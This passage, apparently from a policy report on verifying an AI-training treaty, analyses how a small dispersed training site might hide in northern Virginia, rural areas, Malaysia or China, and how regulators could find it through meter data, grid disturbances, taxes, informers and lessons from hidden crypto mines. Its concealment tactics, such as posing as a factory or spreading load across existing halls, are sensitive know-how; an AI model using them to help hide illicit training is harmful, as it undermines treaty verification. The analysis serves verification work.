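The right value of p is very uncertain. In a 2016 paper in *PLOS ONE*, the physicist David Robert Grimes studied three secrets that eventually came out, including the US National Security Agency's surveillance program. His lowest estimate of the leak rate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 500 people would have only about a 0.05 percent chance of exposing a 100-day run. People might feel more troubled by training that violated a treaty than insiders did by those secrets, but only if they knew about it.

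Most of the 500 would not know. A night technician might see AI servers and assume they were answering customers' questions, as they do in many lawful data centers. Small sites can also run unattended for long periods, or rely on a colocation operator's technicians, who work for dozens of tenants. Adding sites may hardly increase the number of people who understand the whole project, since the same engineers can manage the training software for all of them remotely.

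Contractors who work at many sites are more promising sources. An installation crew that fits identical AI servers in a dozen small halls, each under a different company name, would see a pattern that no single landlord could. Freight companies and the electricians who upgrade power supplies may see it too. A verifier could encourage these people to report by publicizing what counts as a violation, paying rewards and accepting anonymous tips.

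Legal protection for whistleblowers at data centers varies by jurisdiction. EU whistleblower law covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of AI Act violations. California's whistleblower protections at the largest AI developers took effect in January 2026, but they mainly cover employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an electrician at a leased hall in California would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

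## Northern Virginia: a few megawatts among several gigawatts

A small AI training site in Northern Virginia would be nearly invisible to an outsider who sees only regional load or satellite images, but a domestic regulator with the utility's records could find it much more easily. The region has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and a 5 MW site would increase the data center load of Dominion, its main utility, by about one part in 800. But Dominion meters its customers separately, and it has only about fifty data center customers.

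### The market in 2026

Dominion's data center customers reached a combined peak of 4 GW in 2025, the director of its data center practice wrote in a letter to PJM, the regional grid operator (Blackwell, 2026). By autumn 2025 Dominion had connected 450 data centers, which bought more than a quarter of the electricity it sold in Virginia, according to Utility Dive.

Published totals for the market differ. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, attributes 13 percent of the world's reported data center capacity to northern Virginia. The study put the whole state at about 340 data centers and 5 GW, according to VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*, a summary by the state's association of counties. Loudoun County alone used 4.14 GW in 2024, according to the Central Pines Regional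 Council, a planning body in North Carolina, which is more than Dominion reports for its entire territory a year later. The difference is probably due in part to an electric cooperative that also serves data centers in the area, and some sources may be giving capacity instead of actual load.

The number of sites is just as uncertain. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, which uses the Data Center Map database, lists 398 operating data centers in all of Virginia in February 2026 and another 287 planned or under construction. Dominion says it has connected more than 398.

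Dominion's figures imply an average of 9 MW per data center, and the audit commission's imply 15 MW. At most 200 of Dominion's 450 sites could have drawn 20 MW or more at the 2025 peak, because 200 such sites would use the whole 4 GW. At least 250 therefore drew less than 20 MW, and a 5 MW site would be ordinary among them. Virginia has about an eighth of the operating data centers in Pew's national count, so the low end of the earlier U.S. estimate (350 sites of 1 to 20 MW) is probably too low.

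Space and power are both scarce. The property broker CBRE put vacancy in the region's rental data centers at around 1 percent in 2025. Latitude Media gives the region's inventory in early 2024 as 2,060 MW, apparently counting only rental space, with another 889 MW under construction. One percent of the combined total is about 30 MW, enough for six tenants of 5 MW each.

Dominion's chief executive said in 2025 that connecting a typical data center takes four to seven years from the first request. *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the company had 54.9 GW of data center capacity at some stage of contracting in October 2026, of which just over 12 GW had final service agreements. The highest load Dominion has ever served, across all customers, is 24.7 GW, according to *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack, 2026).

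### Five megawatts against the total

| Quantity | Size | 5 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's load on the morning of July 22, 2026 | 99,984 MW | 0.005% |
| Dominion's data center peak in 2025 | 4,000 MW | 0.13% |
| A 5 percent error in forecasting that peak | 200 MW | 2.5% |
| One month's growth in data center load | 67 MW | 7.5% |
| Data center load lost per substation in July 2024 | 50–60 MW | 8–10% |
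| Average data center connected to Dominion | 9 MW | 56% |
| The site's own meter | 5 MW | 100% |

*The forecast error is an assumption. The substation figure comes from the disturbance described below.*

Data center demand in Dominion's territory has grown by 20 percent a year for a decade, according to Utility Dive. At that rate, a 4 GW market adds 800 MW a year, or about 5 MW every two days. The Loudoun figures give a similar pace of 62 MW a month between 2023 and 2024, although the 2023 value was read from a chart.

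Load forecasts are too imprecise to reveal a 5 MW site. Dominion builds a high forecast by modeling its customers in groups and adding up the results, and a low one by modeling the industry as a whole. It then submits the average to PJM. Even if that average were within 5 percent of the true load, which would be good for such a fast-growing industry, the error could be as large as the load of forty 5 MW sites. The present load isn't known that precisely either, since Dominion's figure and the audit commission's differ by about 1 GW, the equivalent of two hundred such sites. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and reenact § 56-598* (2026) directs the utility regulator to investigate load forecasts, but even improved forecasts would be far too imprecise to reveal a site that small.

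An outsider who depends on this kind of data has almost no chance of finding the site. PJM publishes load for large zones, and the zone that includes northern Virginia also has millions of homes whose air conditioners switch on and off all day. Satellite images are a little better because they show individual buildings, but Loudoun had 47 million square feet of data centers in 2025. At the county's 2024 ratio of about 100 watts per square foot, 5 MW would take up 50,000 square feet, about 0.1% of that space. The cooling units, generators and substations that help analysts recognize a data center elsewhere are common here, so they would not show which building to inspect.

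### The customer's own meter

Comparing a site's load with the regional total is misleading when the verifier can see individual accounts. Growth of 67 MW a month at other sites doesn't change the reading on a 5 MW customer's meter. The meter would show the same load factor in Ashburn as in Alaska, and the same swings if a fast enough recorder were attached. A crowded market does, however, increase the number of similar accounts that the verifier has to rule out.

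Dominion has kept detailed meter data on its data center customers since 2013. According to Blackwell's letter, it models the seven largest or fastest-growing ones individually for forecasting and pools the remaining 45 or so. Dominion would include a 5 MW customer in the pool for its forecast but would still bill that customer by name.

A regulator could even record all 450 data centers in ten days by using the 100 portable recorders from the earlier example and leaving each one at a site for two days before moving it. Short driving distances would help. If the test flagged 5 percent of innocent sites, which is only a planning guess, inspectors would have about 22 false alarms to check, which would take a small team a few weeks.

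Fifty customers with 450 data centers have nine each on average, which makes the problem harder. Many of the accounts must belong to cloud companies and large landlords, and a new 5 MW tenant on a landlord's meter looks like the normal leasing of an empty hall. The total load therefore matters again, but only the total for one building, which the landlord can usually break down by hall.

Dominion's records also don't show what the load is used for. Maksimov notes that data center operators report their peak demand when they apply for a connection, but no standard rule requires them to report how their load behaves or to break it down by type of work. If a hidden site had opened its account as a warehouse or a factory, it would not be among the fifty data center customers, and the regulator would have to find it among Dominion's other large accounts with flat loads.

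### What the July 2024 disturbance revealed

NERC's *Incident Review* describes a 2024 accident that gives some idea of how well the grid's operators can distinguish individual sites. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Automatic switches at both ends of the line tried three times to restore it, resulting in six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for about a twentieth of a second.

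Data centers have batteries or flywheels that take over when the voltage drops. Most battery systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers, but many data centers also count the dips, and after three within a minute they typically stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. In total, the customers' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 MW, all of it data center load.

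The review does not give the number of sites. The figure of about 60 comes from *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025) that lists some 60 data center load points at 25 to 30 substations. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) gives a count of about 70 data centers. Both counts could be right, because one connection can supply two buildings.

The most useful detail for a verifier in Bauer's slides is the range of individual losses, from 2 to 85 MW. Investigators working from records after the event could therefore separate out changes smaller than the site discussed here, even though the whole event was 300 times the site's size. The operators on duty had not expected data centers to drop off the grid together after a fault that the grid's own protection had cleared properly.

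The records also didn't show why the load stayed off. NERC's staff learned about the counting of dips only by talking to data center owners and their trade association. Grid records that lacked even this detail about backup power could not have shown what the servers were computing.

Outsiders saw much less. Grid Status' *Byte Blackouts* shows that the drop was an extreme outlier among five-minute load changes in Dominion's zone, so anyone with public data could tell something had happened. But NERC withheld the location and the number of data centers. Reuters (2025) identified the line, near Fairfax, after reviewing thousands of pages of regulatory documents and interviewing about a dozen industry executives.

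A regulator could use such a disturbance to look for undeclared data centers. Because so many sites stayed off the grid for hours, even 15-minute billing data from that evening would show their load falling almost to zero. The regulator could search the other large accounts in the area for the same pattern. A supposed warehouse that dropped its whole load at 7 p.m. and returned late that night probably has a great deal of backup power, which few warehouses need. Hospitals have generators too, but usually only for part of their load. The search would miss any site whose equipment rode through the dips, and it could not distinguish a hidden training site from an honestly declared data center.

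There have been at least two more chances to run this test. PJM reports another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on July 22, 2026, the largest it has experienced. The 2026 loss was nearly as large as Dominion's entire data center peak the year before. Smaller losses are more frequent. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, cites a NERC count of many events above 100 MW across the continent in 2025. The engineer attributes the size of these events to companies reusing the same electrical design across campuses. One more building with that design would therefore attract little notice.

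### Advantages of a crowded market for concealment

Everything a training site needs is already common in northern Virginia. The market adds the equivalent of thirteen 5 MW sites every month, so a truck full of servers, technicians working at night, new chillers on a roof or an unfamiliar company name attracts no attention. Secrecy is also weak evidence of wrongdoing. Pew Research Center's *What we know about energy use at U.S. data centers* notes that some owners of ordinary data centers obscure their locations for security or commercial reasons.

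The region also has a strong fiber network, which the audit commission names as one reason for the market's growth, according to the Cooper Center's *JLARC Report*. Low-communication training hardly needs that network, since each site in the earlier example sends only about one gigabit per second on average.

Dense fiber would matter more to an operator who wanted to avoid the inefficiency of low-communication training. Buildings a few miles apart can share private links fast enough to train in step, as if they were one large data center. But their power use would then rise and fall together, and the utility that serves most of the buildings in this market could compare their loads.

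Many existing customers could also add 5 MW without asking Dominion for anything, because their service agreements cover more power than they use. In July 2025 Dominion had agreements for 9.8 GW of data center capacity, more than twice the 4 GW that the data centers it serves drew at their peak that year. Some of the difference belongs to buildings that are still filling up, and some is a margin that customers will never use.

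Latitude Media lists closeness to federal agencies among the reasons for Virginia's popularity, and some of the region's data centers do government work, including classified work. A treaty partner that suspected the United States of running a secret project would ask to see these buildings first, and the US government would probably be more reluctant to open them than any others.

### Obstacles to concealment

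Scarce grid capacity makes it harder for a newcomer to hide, because Dominion learns who the customer is and how much load it plans years before the power comes on. Someone who wants a new connection has to give Dominion a site plan and proof of control over the land, and pay $250,000 for an engineering study that takes 9 to 12 months. The next contract makes the customer liable for construction costs if it cancels. The customer also puts down deposits on equipment, typically three years before the power comes on, and has to sign a service agreement before Dominion will install a meter.

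The largest projects also appear in public records. Dominion Energy's *Dominion 2026 Submission of Supplemental Projects for Inclusion in the Local Plan* (2026) includes a request, first presented at a December 2023 meeting, for a new substation to serve one data center in Stafford County. A 5 MW site would rarely need its own substation, so this list is of little use for finding one.

A newcomer could avoid the queue by renting, but with vacancy at around 1 percent, landlords can choose their tenants, and brokers follow the available space closely. A run of Grok 4's size needs about 100 MW, more than three times the 30 MW that would be vacant at that rate. An operator could still collect the space slowly or take over other companies' leases, but each deal would add another person who knew about it.

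Residents, reporters and county officials also watch the industry more closely here than almost anywhere else. In March 2025, Loudoun's supervisors ended a rule that had let developers build data centers in some districts without a public hearing. This scrutiny is mostly about noise, power lines and electricity bills, so it falls on large new buildings. A tenant in an existing hall would escape most of it.

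Scarcity therefore makes the region a poor choice for an outsider who needs several sites quickly. It is much less of an obstacle to a cloud company or large landlord that already has dozens of halls there. Such a company could reassign 5 MW in each of twenty buildings without a new lease, a new connection or an unusual delivery. A verifier in northern Virginia should worry mainly about the existing large customers, and there are only about fifty, few enough to examine each one closely.

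### Virginia's reporting rules

Virginia has no central record of energy and water use by large facilities, according to *Bill of the Day*, a list of bills from the Virginia Conservation Network, an environmental group. Several measures in 2025 and 2026 have begun to change this, but most would not identify a 5 MW site.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Would it identify a 5 MW site? |
|---|---|---|
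| State tax on data centers' electricity | In force from July 2026 to June 2028 | Yes, to tax officials, if the site declares itself |
| Reporting of water sales | Starts in January 2027 | No, shows totals only |
| Site assessment for new facilities | Signed into law | No, starts at 100 MW |
| Dominion's rate class for large customers | Approved in November 2025 | No, starts at 25 MW |
| NERC register of computing loads | Draft | Not on its own, starts at 20 MW |
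| PJM register of large users | Proposed | Depends on the threshold |

The tax is the most promising for a verifier, although the state introduced it to raise money. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges every data center operator 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on each data center's monthly electricity use. An operator using a constant 5 MW would pay about $480,000 a year. To collect the tax, officials need to know who operates each data center and how much electricity it uses. That information is close to the register that Virginia lacks.

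According to the law firm Williams Mullen, the tax also covers some electricity that data centers generate for themselves, so officials will have some figures that never appear on a utility bill. The state will refund any revenue above $600 million a year, the amount a constant load of 6.2 GW would produce. If revenue stays below that cap, outsiders will be able to use the published total to better estimate the whole market's electricity use, but not the use of any single site.

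A hidden site could pay the tax as an ordinary data center. If it posed as something else to stay off the list, it would be evading tax. A regulator could look for this by comparing tax returns with Dominion's accounts that have flat loads, and an unexplained 5 MW would give a tax auditor a legal reason to visit. But the law defines a data center as a facility whose "primary services" are handling data, so it might not cover a server hall inside a factory.

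Virginia's localities tax business equipment, with data centers' computers as a separate class, so owners have to declare to the county what their equipment cost. At 2025 prices, H100s for 5 MW of IT load would cost about $120 million. Thousands of ordinary servers drawing the same power could cost a similar amount, so the total would not reveal the site, but an itemized list would.

Outsiders will learn little from the water rule. WHRO's *New regulations beef up data centers' required water use reporting in Virginia* (2026) reports that waterworks will have to break down their monthly sales by category, but that figures for specific facilities remain a trade secret. A site with air-cooled chillers would use little water anyway.

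The remaining measures concern larger loads. MultiState describes a siting bill for facilities that use at least 100 MW, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Environmental Highlights from Virginia's 2026 Legislative Session* confirms that the governor signed a requirement of this kind. The separate rate class that the Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025) approved begins at 25 MW. PJM's proposed register would record where large users are and whether they brought their own power supply, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Legislators and grid planners set these thresholds to cover sites that strain the grid, which a small training site does not do.

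### A hub under another government

The same argument applies in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore and Southeast Asia's main data center hub. One utility, Tenaga Nasional, supplies all of Peninsular Malaysia and meters its large customers separately, and a state committee has vetted new data centers since 2024. Malaysia's government could therefore list 5 MW customers about as easily as Virginia's could. The Malaysian government has less reason to do so, because much of the demand comes from foreign companies whose investment it wants. An American verifier would have to ask Malaysia for the data and would still need the landlords' help to learn who was using each hall.

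In a Chinese cluster, the state owns the grid company and local officials usually help plan the site, so Beijing could know as much about each customer as Dominion does, or more. A foreign verifier would have to get the utility's readings from the government it might suspect. Without them, it would have only images of many similar buildings. Chinese inspectors would have the same difficulty in Virginia. A dense hub therefore hides training very well from foreign verifiers unless the host government cooperates.

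### A lone site on a rural line

A 5 MW site in the countryside would stand out. It would use as much electricity as about 4,000 homes, and rural distribution lines often carry only 5 to 10 MW. The utility's engineers would have to study the request and perhaps rebuild the line. The site could then be the largest load on the line, so its arrival would be obvious from the substation's readings, even without data from the customer's own meter.

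There would also be few similar customers nearby. If the United States has about 6,000 customers of 1 to 20 MW with flat loads, the average is two per county, and many rural counties would have none. A regulator could check every such customer in a county in a day. A row of new chillers beside an isolated building would also be easier to spot in satellite images than it would be in Ashburn.

Isolated data centers are unusual. According to Pew, nine in ten American data centers are within five miles of another, which leaves about 300 that are not. Isolated data centers will become less unusual, since two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas and 39 percent are in counties that have none today. Most of the new ones will be far larger than 5 MW, but they will make data center equipment and staff more familiar there.

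The rural site would hide best by looking like something other than a data center. An old factory may already have a 5 MW connection, so a new occupant would not need to ask for more power. The utility would see the load return and might simply welcome the business. The meter would show a flat load instead of one that followed the factory's shifts, but someone would have to check the readings to notice. In northern Virginia, by contrast, the utility has a whole department that studies data centers, and the difficulty is finding out what each one is doing.

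## Hidden crypto mines: how dispersed computing has been found in practice

China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021 but still has about an eighth of the world's Bitcoin mining, at sites that officials have failed to find or have chosen to leave alone. Malaysia's electric utility has uncovered almost 14,000 illegal mines, all of which were stealing its power. Nobody has searched for hidden AI training on this scale, so these campaigns are the closest thing to a field test of how well governments find small computing sites that run around the clock. The test is imperfect, partly because a training site would probably pay for its power rather than steal it.

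### How much mining survived China's ban

The Bitcoin network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle so that some miner guesses the answer about every ten minutes. Anyone can calculate how many guesses miners worldwide make per second from the difficulty and the pace of successes. This total, the hashrate, necessarily includes the guesses of every miner who earns coins. The usual unit is the exahash per second (EH/s), which is a billion billion guesses per second.

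Dividing the total among countries is harder. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share the rewards, and a pool can see the internet address each member connects from. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used location data from four pools to estimate each country's share. Its *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that China's share fell to zero in July and August 2021, after the government's ban in June, then jumped to 22.3 percent in September and was 21.1 percent the following January.

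The Cambridge researchers doubt that so much mining could vanish and return this quickly, since finding or building that many hidden sites takes more than a month. They think many miners never stopped and probably connected through foreign proxy servers at first, which made them appear to be abroad, then switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer. The same data put 3.1 percent of the world's mining in Germany and 2 percent in Ireland, where the researchers know of no significant mines.

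But part of the fall was real. The Cambridge figures imply a world hashrate of about 149 EH/s in January 2021, and it dropped to 57 EH/s on June 27. Proxies cannot lower the world total. The 30 EH/s that reappeared in China in September could hardly all have been running on June 27, because American miners alone had about 26 EH/s in June. China's share had also been declining before the crackdown (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*).

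The timing of the error is worrying for a verifier because the location data were good enough in ordinary months but failed when the ban gave miners a reason to hide.

Newer estimates rely less on internet addresses. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) bases its figures on pool data, sales of mining machines, and the spread of the software that runs on them. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 14.1 percent of global hashrate, or 145 EH/s, in late 2025. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, gives 12.2 percent, or 115 EH/s, for the third quarter of 2026.

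CryptoQuant, another data company, put the share at 15 to 20 percent in 2025, according to a Reuters report that GulfBase (2025) republished. As a separate indicator, the report cites sales by Canaan, the second-largest maker of mining machines, which earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. Making and selling the machines is still legal there, so Canaan reports these sales even though the mines themselves go unreported.

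*China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) equates about 100 EH/s with 1.3 GW. At that ratio, China's mines would draw 1.5 GW, fifteen times the power needed for the Grok 4-sized run in the first section's example. They would draw more if many of their machines are old.

The 1.5 GW did not necessarily escape a determined search, because the people best placed to find mines often had reasons not to look. Some provinces have more electricity than they can send elsewhere, and a source at a machine maker told Reuters that cash-strapped local governments had overinvested in data centers. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) reports that officials seem to have tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang, in the far west, as long as operators kept quiet. Bloomberg (2021) reports more active support in Jiangxi province, where the Communist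 Party expelled a former official accused of taking bribes and using his power to help mines. The national estimates cannot separate well-hidden mines from protected ones.

### What Chinese officials looked for

In September 2021, China's main planning agency and ten other authorities ordered a nationwide cleanup of cryptocurrency mining. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), local governments' energy-saving performance would be judged partly on whether they stopped new mines. Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币"挖矿"*, a Chinese newspaper article on the campaign, describes how the agencies divided the work. Market regulators checked company registrations, power authorities watched for abnormal electricity use, telecom authorities checked network traffic, and banks looked for unusual money flows.

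The largest mines closed first. Inner Mongolia shut down 45 in the first nine months of 2021, which was expected to save 6.58 terawatt-hours a year. That is an average of 17 MW per mine, within the range of a dispersed training site. But most of these mines had probably opened before the ban, when they had little reason to hide and could buy power under their own names. Sichuan had a list of 26 suspected mines by June 2021, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). These quick closures show that a government can shut down known sites, which is easier than finding new ones.

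Huanqiu reports that China had closed nearly all its large mines by the end of 2021. Yet the Cambridge estimate for January 2022 implies about 40 EH/s in the country. Even if every machine was as efficient as the best then on sale, at roughly 30 watts per trillion guesses a second, the surviving mines would have drawn about 1.2 GW. If none was larger than 1 MW, there must have been more than a thousand. The Cambridge researchers list small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity among the main ways miners hid.

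Yunnan province has many small hydroelectric plants, and some had been illegally selling power to off-grid mines. In December 2021 the province's energy bureau said it had ended these sales, saving 2 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of about 230 MW. Because the miners paid the plants directly, the grid company may have had no meter to read. A regulator could still spot such sales in the plants' generation records, as the EIA did in the United States.

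#### Network addresses

Network traffic revealed much smaller mines. A mining machine regularly contacts its pool, and many pools' addresses are well known, so a telecom authority can list the customers that connect to them. Jiangsu province found 4,502 addresses connecting to pools this way. It estimated that they used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 10.8 MW, or 2.4 kW per address, which is less than a typical Bitcoin mining machine uses.

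Fortune (2021) reported that about a fifth of the Jiangsu addresses belonged to public institutions. Neighboring Zhejiang looked specifically for people who mined with public resources. CoinDesk (2021) reports that the province screened 4,699 suspect addresses and traced 184 of them to 77 public bodies. By choosing bodies with many addresses, inspectors covered 119 of the 184 addresses (65 percent) while visiting only 20 of the bodies (26 percent).

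These searches did not end the mining. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021, according to the news site Forkast. Some miners used proxies to hide their connection to the mining pool.

The method's success depended little on the amount of traffic. Forkast also reports that the Jiangsu addresses together sent about 137 megabits per second, or 30 kilobits each. A single training site in the earlier low-communication example sends about a gigabit per second, more than seven times as much as all the mines Jiangsu found. But a training site would exchange data with the operator's other sites, so there would be no public pool address to reveal it. Its traffic would look much like that of a company copying backups between offices. A telecom authority would do better to look for groups of sites that exchange similar amounts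 of data on a regular schedule.

#### Mines posing as data centers

Some miners presented their sites as cloud computing or data centers. They had a financial reason, because the 2021 order added 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour to the price of electricity for mining, or about 45 million yuan a year for a 17 MW mine. The utility can apply the surcharge only if it knows the customer is mining, and it cannot tell a mine from a data center by a flat load.

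In June 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) therefore told data center operators to check their own sites immediately and stop any mining by themselves or their customers. Each operator also had to sign a pledge, which went into the city's public credit records. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices.

A similar rule for training would be harder for hosts to follow. A Bitcoin machine does nothing except mine, so a technician who sees one knows what the tenant is doing. An AI server could be training a model or answering customers' questions.

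### The view from abroad

Foreign analysts have had trouble telling which part of China the mines are in. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) notes that public data have no regional breakdown for China. Its reporters pointed to Xinjiang because people who trade and ship mining machines told them where the machines were going. TheMinerMag could not confirm anonymous posts claiming that police there had seized hundreds of thousands of machines.

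In December 2025 the head of a Chinese chip company announced that inspections in Xinjiang had shut down at least 400,000 mining machines, with a combined hashrate of about 100 EH/s. Harper's industry sources gave a similar figure. The world hashrate had fallen sharply, but TheEnergyMag found that the steepest drop, about 200 EH/s, was at two pools that mainly serve North America, where a cold snap had led miners to cut their power use. Pools of Chinese origin lost about 100 EH/s, and most recovered within days. Only one of them was still down, by about 20 EH/s. At Harper's ratio, that is about 260 MW, compared with 1.3 GW for the announced 100 EH/s.

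The smaller number may also be too low. TheEnergyMag thinks some mines may have switched off while inspectors were in the area and restarted when they left, so the data would show only a brief dip. A domestic regulator could check this with ordinary meter readings, because a customer whose power use dropped during every inspection would be easy to spot. A foreign verifier with only the global figures could not tell whether a dip came from mines closing, mines pausing, or bad weather in Texas.

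### Malaysia's search for stolen power

Malaysia's campaign targets electricity theft, whatever the power is used for. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises that illegally used power for mining between 2020 and August 2025 and lost 4.57 billion ringgit, according to Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025). Deutsche Welle puts the loss at more than $1 billion.

The mines were small. Between 2022 and May 2026, the authorities carried out 3,049 raids and seized 75,578 machines, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is an average of 25 machines per raid, which would draw about 75 kW at 3 kW each. Recent cases are similar:

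| Place and date | Machines | Premises | Approximate power per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, July 2026 | 71 | 4 | 53 kW |
| Perak, July 2026 | 62 | 2 | 93 kW |
| Perak, November 2026 | 48 | Probably 1 | 144 kW |

*Power assumes 3 kW per machine. The cases come from The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026), The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026) and Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*.*

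The losses give a rough idea of how long a mine lasted. Tenaga lost about 330,000 ringgit per premises. At an assumed price of 0.50 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that is 660,000 kilowatt-hours, or about a year's use by a 75 kW mine. The estimate is imprecise because the raids and the losses cover different periods and the utility had to estimate the unmetered electricity. The Johor mines had been running for only about a month when police arrived.

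If police find mines at random times, after an average of one year, they have a 24 percent chance of finding a given mine within 100 days. An operator with one mine would probably complete a 100-day training run, while an operator with a hundred should expect to lose about 24 of them. The one-year average covers only the mines that Tenaga found, so the true survival rate is higher.

Raids often found a mine but not the person running it. The 3,049 raids led to 629 arrests, so at least 79 percent led to none. The property owner may then be the only person the utility can reach. Yahya (2026), in *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB*, reports that Tenaga has billed landlords hundreds of thousands of ringgit for power that tenants used to mine in rented houses.

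#### Measuring the gap

Theft leaves a gap between the power a utility supplies and the power it bills for. To find the gap, Tenaga is testing meters on distribution transformers, each of which supplies a group of nearby customers. The calculation is

unbilled power = power leaving the transformer − total of customers' meters − losses in the wires.

Suppose a transformer supplies 300 kW, its customers' meters add up to 213 kW, and the wires lose 12 kW. The remaining 75 kW is what an average illegal mine draws. If the same mine paid for its power, the customers' meters would add up to 288 kW and no power would be unaccounted for.

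The meter has to be close to the theft to detect it, because on a line that carries 10 MW, an error of one percentage point in the estimated losses is 100 kW, enough to hide an average mine. Smart meters at individual premises also help because they report use in real time and can detect tampering. According to Eng in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*, Tenaga also keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants to guide inspections. The transformer meters are still a pilot project, so the utility probably found most of the 13,827 premises in other ways.

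A 75 kW mine that pays for its electricity would still be unusual in a rented house, since it would use as much as some sixty American households. The same load would be ordinary in a factory or a large shop. Stealing several megawatts would leave a gap between the electricity supplied and billed that no estimate of losses could explain, but a paying customer of that size is one of thousands.

Nobody knows how many mines in Malaysia pay for their power, because the authorities running the campaign have no reason to look for them. Philpot estimates the country's total hashrate at about 6 EH/s. If a typical machine there computes 100 trillion hashes per second, that is about 60,000 machines. The authorities have seized more than that since 2022, so miners seem to have replaced the machines they lost.

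### Kazakhstan and Venezuela

In Kazakhstan, the mines became a problem because of their combined demand. Many miners moved there from China, and the country's share of world mining reached 18.1 percent in August 2021. Power shortages followed, and the government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. By the Cambridge estimates, Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October and was 24.8 EH/s in January 2022, though blackouts and a week-long internet shutdown caused part of that decline. Philpot's 2026 figure is about 15 EH/s.

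At 30 watts per trillion guesses a second, the peak corresponds to at least 0.8 GW. A load that large can strain a national grid whether or not the miners pay for their electricity, but the strain does not show which buildings are responsible. A Grok 4-sized training run would draw 100 MW, an eighth as much, and would be much harder to notice in a national total.

Venezuela's government reaffirmed a complete ban on crypto mining in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that the country's hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. A Venezuelan mining analyst told Philpot that the state itself runs most of the mines, using power that the grid cannot otherwise use, while cracking down on private miners in residential areas. A government in that position could send a treaty body a long, accurate list of raids and leave out its own sites.

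### Who paid for the electricity

| Search | What officials found | Size | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia, 2021 | 45 mines | 17 MW on average | Probably the miners |
| Yunnan, 2021 | Hydro plants supplying mines | 230 MW in total | The miners, directly to the plants |
| Jiangsu, 2021 | 4,502 network addresses | 2.4 kW on average | Public institutions for perhaps a fifth, unknown for the rest |
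| Malaysia, 2020–2025 | 13,827 premises | About 75 kW on average | Nobody |

Only the Malaysian mines left a gap between power supplied and power billed. When an employee mined at a Chinese university, the utility billed the university correctly, and only the university's staff could have noticed that the bill was unusually high. The same would be true of a training site hidden behind the meter of a hospital or factory whose managers knew nothing about it.

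A hidden training site would most resemble the Inner Mongolian mines in size and in how it paid for electricity. But many of those mines had operated openly, so a verifier can learn the least from them about searching. There is little evidence on how often officials find a multi-megawatt mine that was secret from the beginning and paid its bills. One possible example comes from St. Petersburg, Russia, where police seized more than 2,700 machines in a single raid, according to a CryptoNews headline that TheMinerMag lists. Those machines would draw about 8 MW.

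### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Stealing electricity can make an unprofitable mine profitable, but a year's electricity for AI chips costs only about 3 percent of their purchase price. The H100s for a 5 MW site would cost about $120 million, while mining machines for the same load would cost about $5 million, assuming $3,000 each. An AI operator who stole electricity would be risking the chips for a small saving, so the method that found the Malaysian mines would probably find few training sites.

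Amateurs also ran many of the mines. Running a few dozen machines in a house on stolen power takes a technician and an internet connection, and the owner can buy more machines after a raid. A company or state with $120 million worth of chips at one site could afford professional engineers, a proper lease and a plausible cover business. The mines that officials found were therefore probably easier to catch than a well-run training site of the same size would be.

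The chip supply chain gives verifiers an advantage. Even for mining machines, which are cheap and legal to make in China, a mining revival that the government had not acknowledged showed up in a manufacturer's revenue figures and traders' gossip. Nvidia and a few other companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, and a regulator can demand their sales records and trace the serial numbers. The Megaspeed case shows that buyers can still get around such controls, and tracking new sales does little about chips that an operator owned before a ban. Chinese miners already had their machines when the 2021 ban came. Many moved them abroad, and the world hashrate had almost fully recovered by that December.

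A government would also probably try harder to find illegal training than illegal mining. Malaysia treats mining as a theft problem, and Chinese provinces had reasons to ignore it. Under a treaty on dangerous AI, a hidden site could be a matter of national security, and governments might use intelligence agencies and offer informers much larger rewards. China's surviving 12 percent is therefore a poor forecast of how much training would escape detection.

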